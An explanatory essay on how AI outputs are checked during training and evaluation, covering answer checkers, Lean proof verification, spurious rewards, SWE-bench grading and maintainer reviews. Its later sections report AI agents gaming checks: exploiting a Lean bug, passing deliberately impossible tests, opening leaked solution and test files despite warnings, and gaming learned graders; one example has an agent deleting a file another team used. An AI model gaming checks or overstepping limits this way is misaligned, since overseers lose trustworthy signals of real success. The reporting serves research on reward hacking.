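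Outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%. One forecaster says 70% and another says 60%, and the grader scores each by the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The worse forecaster scores better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The better forecaster would need about 230 independent questions of this kind to have a 95% chance of being ahead overall. A weather service can collect that many in a year, but a company may choose a new strategy once in five years, and it never sees how the rejected strategies would have turned out.

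Even a clear outcome may not show who was responsible for it. The discussion under Wentworth's essay describes a product that works only if all 100 of its makers do their part correctly. If the product fails, the person who built the backup yellow connector doesn't know whether the connector was at fault, and finding out could be a large project.

For some tasks, waiting to see the results settles little. For example, experts may still disagree about a research direction two years later. For other tasks, waiting is too dangerous. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) noted this about judging whether an AI agent's actions would harm someone.

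### Is checking easier than doing?

If checking work is usually easier than doing it, people could supervise AI systems on tasks they could not do themselves. Leike (2022) argues that checking is easier in many fields. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well. A buyer can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one, and companies judge employees in a small fraction of the time the employees spend working.

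Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while its four reviews take 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. For papers rated good enough for a talk or special mention, Leike puts agreement on acceptance at 94%.

Much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly on rejections. At 77% agreement and the same acceptance rate, each committee would reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. The reviews still contain information, but agreement does not establish that the papers are good, since both committees may share a blind spot. Leike accepts that the figures concern getting a paper into NeurIPS, which may differ from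 advancing knowledge.

The essay also appeals to computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Here "quickly" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding values that make a 60-variable logical formula true could take decades by trying every combination, but checking one set of values takes a moment. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check.

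NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so we can't infer from this belief how many real tasks are like that. The fridge example is not a formal problem, because the buyer lacks a way to write down what counts as best, not computing power.

Confirming a flaw is also easier than ruling out flaws. If a second model points to a line of code and gives an input that makes it fail, a programmer can confirm the bug quickly, as Leike emphasised in a 2023 talk. Confirming that the code has no bugs is much harder, because the programmer has to consider every input. Similarly, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

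A customer can often avoid this difficulty by refusing work that is hard to check. Someone who needs a program that stops can reject any submission that doesn't come with a short proof that it stops. Wei cites Brandolini's law, that refuting nonsense takes far more energy than producing it. The same answer applies here, because an editor can demand a source for every statement and check a sample. If a careless writer makes 20 false statements in an essay of 200, a random sample of 20 has about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. The chance is only 10% if the essay's one false statement is a planted lie.

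Wentworth objects that a checker has to know what to look for. He argues that most household goods have flaws that buyers would pay to fix but never notice, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows air out of the room and so draws warm air in from outside. A buyer who feels the cold breeze may not realise this. Wentworth expects the same failure in much of the work that people delegate to AI.

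A commenter replied that closer study of popular products mostly turns up clever features that buyers had missed, and that a purchase can be worthwhile even if a long investigation could improve the product. In his essay, Leike concedes part of Wentworth's point, saying that nutritional supplements often lack their claimed ingredients or benefits because buyers would need laboratory equipment to check. The two sides mainly disagree about whether supplements or smartphones are the better model for work done by AI, and neither has measured how often each kind of case occurs.

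Training makes the objection stronger. A commenter on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of Leike's plan, argued that rewarding research that looks promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them. Leike accepts that deliberately misleading work may be much harder to check, such as a backdoor planted in a model by someone who controls only the random numbers used in training. He also accepts that if reviewers can't safely run code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In an experiment Leike described in 2024, people judged code without running it. Those who saw a model's criticisms did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

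The relative difficulty of checking and doing a task also changes as models improve. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that coding agents can now produce complex solutions easily and that reliable checking has become the harder problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that checking what agents have done often limits their training more than their ability does. If a programmer needs ten hours to write a feature and two hours to review one, checking takes a fifth as long as doing. Once a model can write the feature in ten minutes, the two-hour review takes twelve times as long as the writing.

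## Answer keys and proof checkers as rewards

When checking becomes the slow part of the work, the obvious remedy is to automate it. Automated checking has gone furthest in mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with a key or check a whole proof written in a formal language.

In RLVR, developers adjust the model's parameters to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − *β* × distance from the starting model

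The distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved during training, and *β* sets the penalty for moving them. Some developers set *β* to zero. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is the share of attempts that pass. Nothing else about an attempt, such as its reasoning or clarity, enters the formula.

### Four attempts at one problem

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are both, so the key says 47. GRPO converts the rewards of a group of attempts into "advantages":

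advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

| Working | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 + 20 − 6 | 47 | 1 | +1 |
| 33 + 20, forgetting the overlap | 53 | 0 | −1 |
| 34 + 20 − 7, two miscounts that cancel | 47 | 1 | +1 |
| 33 + 20 − 6 | forty-seven | 0 | −1 |

The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The algorithm makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the first and third attempts more likely, and every token in the other two less likely. It therefore reinforces the two miscounts. It also discourages the sound working in the last row, because this checker compares characters.

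Training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If only the first attempt had passed, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others would each get −0.58. If all four had passed or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the group would be useless for training. For a model that solves a problem 10% of the time, this happens in about 66% of groups of four but only about 19% of groups of 16.

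GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far one round of training can move a token's probability. It divides the new probability by the old one and stops pushing the probability further once the ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2.

### From Tülu 3 to 2026

The name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, a training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024. DeepSeek popularised the method in 2025 with its R1 model, which it trained with checkable rewards and GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report that RLVR is now the basis of most open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

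By 2026, developers often combined several kinds of grader. Tencent's report on its Yuanbao search agent, *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), describes exact matching for problems with one fixed answer, trained models that decide whether a differently worded answer means the same thing, and test cases for code. When Tencent trained specialist models for subjects such as mathematics, it began with problems of intermediate difficulty, which for mathematics and coding meant those a reference model solved 30% to 90% of the time. Easier and harder problems too often give every attempt the same reward.

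### Matching a final answer

An answer checker extracts the final answer, often from a box that the prompt asks for, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the key. Its most common mistake is rejecting correct answers. In one set of tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers. Another study re-examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct.

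*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested checkers on reference answers rewritten in forms guaranteed to be mathematically equal to the originals, so every rejection was an error and no one had to judge individual cases. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Many of the wrongful rejections were caused by a final full stop or a line break. One checker also accepted wrong answers because it allowed a small percentage error. Whenever the key was 10,000 or more, it accepted answers that were off by one, a classic mistake in counting problems.

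Before training starts, someone has to judge which answers the checker should treat as equal, for example whether to accept 0.33 for one third. Rule-based checkers still reject some correct answers. TinyV corrects some of these errors by using a small model to recheck only the answers that the rules reject. This improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points and made each training step 6% longer, but the study did not report how many wrong answers the small model accepted.

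Right answers from bad reasoning are harder to deal with, because the checker tests only the answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured this on decisions made under a policy. The policy was a program, so the experimenters could compute exactly whether each reason a model cited had affected the decision. A check on the decision alone picked the unfaithful explanation over the faithful one 50.4% of the time. A result near chance is expected, since two explanations that end in the same decision earn the same reward.

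### Checking a formal proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. An attempt that reaches the right answer through two miscounts that cancel out would fail, because neither false count has a proof.

The kernel checks the proof against a formal statement of the problem, which someone has to write. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five widely used sets of Lean problems and found many statements that did not mean what their authors intended.

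Some of these faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. This makes the claim that *a* − *b* + *b* always equals *a* false in Lean, since the left side is 3 when *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. In other cases the translator left out part of the problem. One problem required proving an inequality and finding the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version included only the inequality.

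A third kind of fault makes a problem trivial. One statement assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than a certain length, but the definition of a period included zero, and every sequence "repeats" after zero steps. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a very short proof unrelated to the problem would pass the checker.

Automated searches of 13 versions of these problem sets, about 10,000 problems in all, raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these warnings, the computer could prove that the problem statement was faulty. These figures are not error rates, because many versions contain copies of the same problems and many of the warnings may be false alarms. Some faults raise scores by making a problem too easy, and others lower scores by making it impossible.

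Once people have confirmed that a Lean statement matches the original question, they don't need to use their judgment again for that problem, and comparing a few lines of Lean with the question takes far less work than reading a long proof. This helps less when nobody reads the statements. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that automatically translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

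Proof checkers can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success on a theorem that the kernel had not properly checked. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect models trained with reinforcement learning to find any such loophole that raises their reward. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and the Lean community has released a stricter checker.

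### Grading a written proof

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, so whoever grades an attempt has to judge whether a skipped step is obvious or a gap. An expert may need hours to grade a proof several pages long. That is too slow for training, so developers use models as graders.

Most of the measurements that Gupta and Joshi collected come from models grading short answers or single steps, so they are only indirect evidence about whole proofs, but they are not encouraging. One grader without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. In another study, training with graders that were right 81% of the time or less made the model worse, while training with graders that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

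Grading each step separately does not necessarily help. When researchers trained a model against one step-by-step grader and then rephrased the model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain had come from wording. In a more extreme case, a grader tended to accept anything that opened like reasoning, and by the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

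### Does a deterministic checker remove the error?

Textbooks and surveys often present RLVR as a solution to the errors of learned graders. One survey that Gupta and Joshi discuss says RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

There is some truth in this. If errors strike at random, a right attempt earns more than a wrong one by an average of

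*J* = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate

On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Its *J*, which is one minus the sum of these two error rates, was about 0.90. A model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its *J* was about 0.50. Theory predicts that the speed of learning is proportional to *J*, so learning stops when *J* is zero and reverses when it is negative.

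Models can often learn from a much weaker signal. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes *J* 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, and it reached 75.9% with clean rewards. A model from Meta's open Llama family collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so the theory leaves out some property of the model that affects the result.

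However, a deterministic checker makes the same mistake on the same input every time, so a model can learn to exploit it. A consistent false pass can therefore be more dangerous than an erratic one. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, models exploited some faults that always accepted a trigger word, but not one that accepted its trigger only half the time.

Gupta and Joshi give an example in which the checker worked exactly as specified. Models had to find a general rule that explained a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether an answer gave each example the right label. Trained models learned to list the examples with their labels instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The reward and the true success rate diverged from about step 250 of training. A stricter check, which also tested the answer on logically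 equivalent versions of the task, kept the two close.

A developer cannot detect such a problem from the rewards alone. Two runs can produce identical attempts and rewards, and so identical training data, even if every accepted attempt is right in one run and some are wrong in the other. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that the information available during RLVR is generally not enough to detect accepted errors, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing correct responses. They propose auditing some of the attempts with a separate source of truth and using the results to correct training. In their experiments, these partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

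A deterministic checker therefore removes one source of error, a learned grader's bias toward certain wording, but the gap between the criterion and the goal remains.

### Rewards that carry no information

If a reward is unrelated to correctness, *J* is zero and a model should learn nothing from it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps on the same problems in each run, changing only the reward rule. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

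| Rule for a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The answer matches the key | 29.1 |
| The answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| The answer matches a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| The response contains any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The reward for wrong answers is easier to explain than the coin flip. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right one, so the reward still went to mostly correct working, and a model had to finish its reasoning and state an answer to earn it. The coin flip is harder to explain because it is as likely to reward an attempt as to penalise it, so its effects on the model should cancel out.

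Shao and colleagues traced the remaining push to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the ratio of new to old probability is limited to between 0.8 and 1.2, penalties stop lowering the probability of a token that starts at 0.9 once it reaches 0.72. The upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops rewards from raising it. Over many updates, this asymmetry favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When they switched clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, and separate runs got better or worse by chance.

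Before training, this model already put Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. It got 60.9% of the answers with code right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its answers contained code. Forcing each answer to begin with a promise to use Python raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, and random rewards brought little improvement in Llama models or in OLMo, another open family.

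Later work disputes this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains largely to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that uninformative rewards push the model towards recalling memorized answers.

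*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) calculates that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal, and reports gains on some models outside the Qwen family. It suggests that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are, which can help a strong model. It also argues that its training problems were not in Qwen's training data, but the contamination argument is about the test questions, so this does not answer it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. On this account, random-reward training brings out abilities that the starting model already has and the prompt can elicit.

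These explanations can all be partly right, and under each of them a model can score much higher on a benchmark without learning anything from the reward. But the answer key had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, a competition whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A developer who wants to know what a model has learned from an answer key should therefore run the same training with rewards assigned by coin flip, on several model families, and test on new questions. Few have done so, and 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used a Qwen model.

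### The computer-checked proofs of autumn 2026

The strongest case for mechanical checking comes from a problem that nobody had solved. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, one of which is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found a flow that breaks down this way in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

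The Lean certificate showed that the proof was valid, so nobody had to trust the agents or follow the 2.7 million messages between them. Scientific American wrote that the certificate "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. Mathematicians have begun to rely on such certificates when deciding what to announce. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes Lean as a way to time-stamp a result before anyone has written it up readably. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, held back one result because the Lean check had not finished.

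People still had to check that the theorem was the right one. OpenAI's fluid has a smooth outside force acting on it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether that meets the terms of the prize. This can't be checked in Lean, but it can be checked against the institute's official text, which lists four statements and accepts a proof of any one of them. OpenAI proved statement C, which allows a smooth force. OpenAI reports that its agents had also found a breakdown with no outside force, but in the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction).

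Lean can also check proofs that people found long ago. The week before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Fortnow says "hardly caused a stir". Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, had proved the theorem in the 1990s.

Formal checking works best on famous problems, because experts have already agreed on the exact statement and many of them will read the Lean version. A training run may use thousands of obscure problems whose formal statements no one has read closely. The Navier–Stokes agents also found their proof before another model translated it into Lean. The result is therefore direct evidence that Lean can verify finished proofs, but weaker evidence that it works as a training reward.

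### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve important open problems, but they object that AI companies treat solving them as a benchmark, while mathematicians treat it as a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding, according to 刘's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

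The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of understanding, because it usually took a new idea or method. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea until students could learn it. They fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster will damage this process, because hurried announcements leave little time to extract the new ideas or credit earlier work. Students also lose, since teachers set them problems mainly to develop their abilities.

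Goodhart's law can apply even when a proof checker makes no mistakes. A correct Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true, but if the goal is understanding, a proof that teaches nobody anything still passes. Improving Lean would not fix this, because Lean checks only whether the proof is correct.

The medallists also say AI could strengthen mathematical research. Some mathematicians disagree with them about the danger. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs much as they have interpreted this one.

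Both sides accept that the proofs are correct, but they disagree about what people will gain from them. A reader of Fortnow's post asked whether Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in the early 2000s, had advanced mathematics or just solved a problem. Another replied that he had advanced it, because other mathematicians went on to use the same techniques elsewhere. Applying that test to the Navier–Stokes proof will take years and the judgment of people who work in the field.

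## Unit tests as the measure of working code

Few programs come with a proof that they are correct, so developers of AI systems use unit tests instead, both to grade coding agents and to train them. A set of tests covers far fewer cases than a proof, so it can accept incorrect code. It can also reject correct code, because test writers often have one particular solution in mind.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

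Researchers built the SWE-bench benchmark from the history of open-source software projects. People propose changes to these projects by submitting pull requests, which contain the new code. The projects' maintainers review the requests and decide which to merge into the official version. In a SWE-bench task, an agent receives the code as it stood before someone fixed a reported problem, along with the text of the report, and has to write a patch that fixes the problem.

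The grader does not compare the agent's patch with the human one. It applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass on the human fix. They check that the patch solves the reported problem.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass on both versions. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.

The patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

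In an invented example, a program splits a bill into equal shares in whole cents. A user reports that when three people split 100 cents, the shares add up to only 99. A maintainer fixes this by giving the leftover cents to the first people on the list, one each, and adds a test that checks that the shares are 34, 33 and 33. An older test checks that a 90-cent bill splits into 30, 30 and 30.

| Patch | 100 cents (fail-to-pass) | 90 cents (pass-to-pass) | 101 cents (no test) | Verdict |
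|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33, 33, 33 | 30, 30, 30 | 33, 33, 33 | Fail |
| The maintainer's fix | 34, 33, 33 | 30, 30, 30 | 34, 34, 33 | Pass |
| Always add a cent to the first share | 34, 33, 33 | 31, 30, 30 | 34, 33, 33 | Fail |
| Add one cent to the first share if any are left over | 34, 33, 33 | 30, 30, 30 | 34, 33, 33 | Pass |
| Give the leftover cents to the last people | 33, 33, 34 | 30, 30, 30 | 33, 34, 34 | Fail |

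The patch that always adds a cent fails the older test. But the patch that adds one cent if any are left over is a false pass, because it passes both tests and still loses a cent on a bill of 101. A patch that gives the leftover cents to the last people is a false fail, because its shares always add up and the user's report did not mention who should pay the extra.

Adding a test for 101 cents would catch the false pass but wouldn't fix the false fail. If the new test required exactly 34, 34 and 33, it would reject the correct patch again. Fixing the false fail requires a looser test that accepts any shares that add up to the bill and differ by at most one cent.

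### Checking the checker

Some agents operate a whole computer, reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The grader for these tasks is often a short program that inspects the machine when the agent has finished. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on training such an agent, requires each checker to meet two conditions before the team uses it for reinforcement learning:

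checker(starting state) = 0
checker(reference solution) = 1

The reference solution is a finished state that the team's own system produced. SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests meet the same conditions. They fail on the old code, which is the starting state, and pass with the human fix, which is the reference solution.

An agent can earn the reward by doing nothing if the checker accepts the starting state. A checker that rejects the reference solution may also reject every other good solution, leaving the agent nothing to learn from.

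These conditions are necessary but cover only two of the many states an agent could leave the machine in. Suppose the task is to sort a spreadsheet of expenses by date, and the checker tests only whether the earliest expense is in the top row. The unsorted sheet scores 0 and the sorted one scores 1, as required, but an agent that only moves the earliest expense to the top also scores 1. *UI-Mate* warns that the checker and the reference solution can share a blind spot, in which case their agreement shows only that they are consistent with each other.

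To make shared blind spots less likely, the team has one system build the task and its reference solution, and another write the checker from the task's description without seeing how the first reached its solution. The team then alters a successful state to make a plausible wrong answer, such as the sheet with one row moved, and tests whether the checker rejects it. It also builds a different valid answer, such as a sorted sheet that lists two expenses from the same day in the opposite order, and tests whether the checker accepts it.

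Attempts by real agents reveal further faults, for example when an application stores a correct result in an unexpected form. After each repair, the team repeats all earlier checks, because a change that stops a false pass can easily cause a false fail.

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

People often read SWE-bench scores as the share of real software problems that an agent can fix. In March 2026, METR published a study of how many patches that pass the benchmark's tests would be merged by a project's maintainers. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for unfair tests. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from four versions of Anthropic's Claude and from OpenAI's GPT-5. The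 maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Maintainers do not always agree, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted about 68%. METR counted that rate as a score of 100%, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two figures imply that the maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

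The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had bugs or did not solve the reported problem, and others solved it but broke other code, all faults that the tests were meant to catch. Many other patches worked but were too long or ignored the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to poor code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

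To test whether maintainers were rejecting patches only over finishing touches, METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of their automated scores.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of satisfying a maintainer, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the work, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025, so the gap may be different for current agents.

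Maintainers may have recognised human patches that their projects had merged, which would have raised the 68% and exaggerated the gap. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents and could have hidden part of the gap. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty.

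The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but this difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were state of the art at release.

METR's smaller study from August 2025 had a similar result. METR staff did the reviewing, and none of the agent submissions that they read was usable as it stood. The study's 18 tasks were much larger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The reviewers found formatting or typing faults in eight of the 11 submissions that failed the tests and in three of the four that passed. In that tiny sample, passing the tests gave little indication of whether the rest of the work was done properly.

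### Tests that reject good code

METR found little sign that the tests reject valid patches. Its maintainers reviewed the 31 AI patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and found valid patches for only one task. With so few tasks, the true share of tasks with wrongly rejected patches could still be as high as about 19%.

The problem is much larger on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and some models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, running the code where necessary, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five experienced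 engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

Most of the flaws can make good code fail. Some tests require a detail that the instructions do not mention, like the order of the shares in the bill example. Some instructions leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce, and others point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The audit also found tests that check too little, which let incomplete work pass. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review.

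OpenAI traces these faults to how people write pull requests. Contributors and maintainers often discuss a change at length before settling on it, then write tests to check that particular change. They don't design the tests to fairly evaluate every possible solution by someone who missed the discussion.

Models can pass even broken tasks. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The latter figure is higher than the share of tasks that OpenAI considers sound, so models must have passed some of the broken ones. Tests that check too little would explain some of these passes. In others, a model may have guessed an unstated detail or remembered the original fix from its training data. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding serious faults in SWE-bench Verified, but it has now withdrawn that recommendation.

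### Agents that exploit the tests

A programmer could write the faulty bill-splitting patch by mistake. An agent can also target the tests themselves, for example by changing them or by writing code that recognises them. This form of reward hacking is hard to measure because correct solutions and exploits both pass the tests, so researchers have built tasks in which exploitation leaves clear evidence.

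*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. In the bill example, a test might require the three shares of 100 cents to add up to 99. The agents were told to follow the instructions, so any pass meant that the agent had prioritized the tests over the instructions. To check that the altered tests were impossible to pass honestly, the researchers ran them on the human fix and on the unchanged code, and discarded any SWE-bench task where either passed.

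GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible SWE-bench tasks in which a single expected result was wrong, but 2.9% of short programming puzzles altered in the same way. On another set of puzzles, where two tests contradicted each other, a strict prompt that told the agent to stop and explain any flawed test reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt asked the agent both to follow the instructions and to pass all the tests. A high pass rate under that prompt is weaker evidence of bad conduct, because an agent that exploits the tests may only be choosing between two conflicting orders.

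Strict wording helped less on the larger SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%. Giving the agent a way to stop and ask for human help reduced the rate further, to 9%. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) gives agents a visible opportunity to cheat. It takes 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands and adds a folder containing the reference solution and the tests. A monitoring program records whenever an agent opens these files. The researchers ran five models on every task under five prompts, ranging from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the files.

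| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using leaked information | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

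Roth and colleagues consider the general warning to avoid unintended solutions the most realistic case, because developers rarely know in advance which weakness an agent will find. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models and raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under that warning, agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. Half of the first openings came in the first quarter of a run, so agents often were not opening the files as a last resort.

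These rates may understate cheating, because the monitoring program would miss any exploit that did not involve the folder. They may also overstate it, because the note inside the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 disclosed in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, which many employers would not call cheating.

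The widest comparison of recent models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents built on 20 models cheated while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Each scenario ran five times, so 0.8% is about one run in 125, and small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, for example, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

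Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than exploiting a test. In one of its examples, an agent freeing up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent might do this carelessly, without trying to fool a grader.

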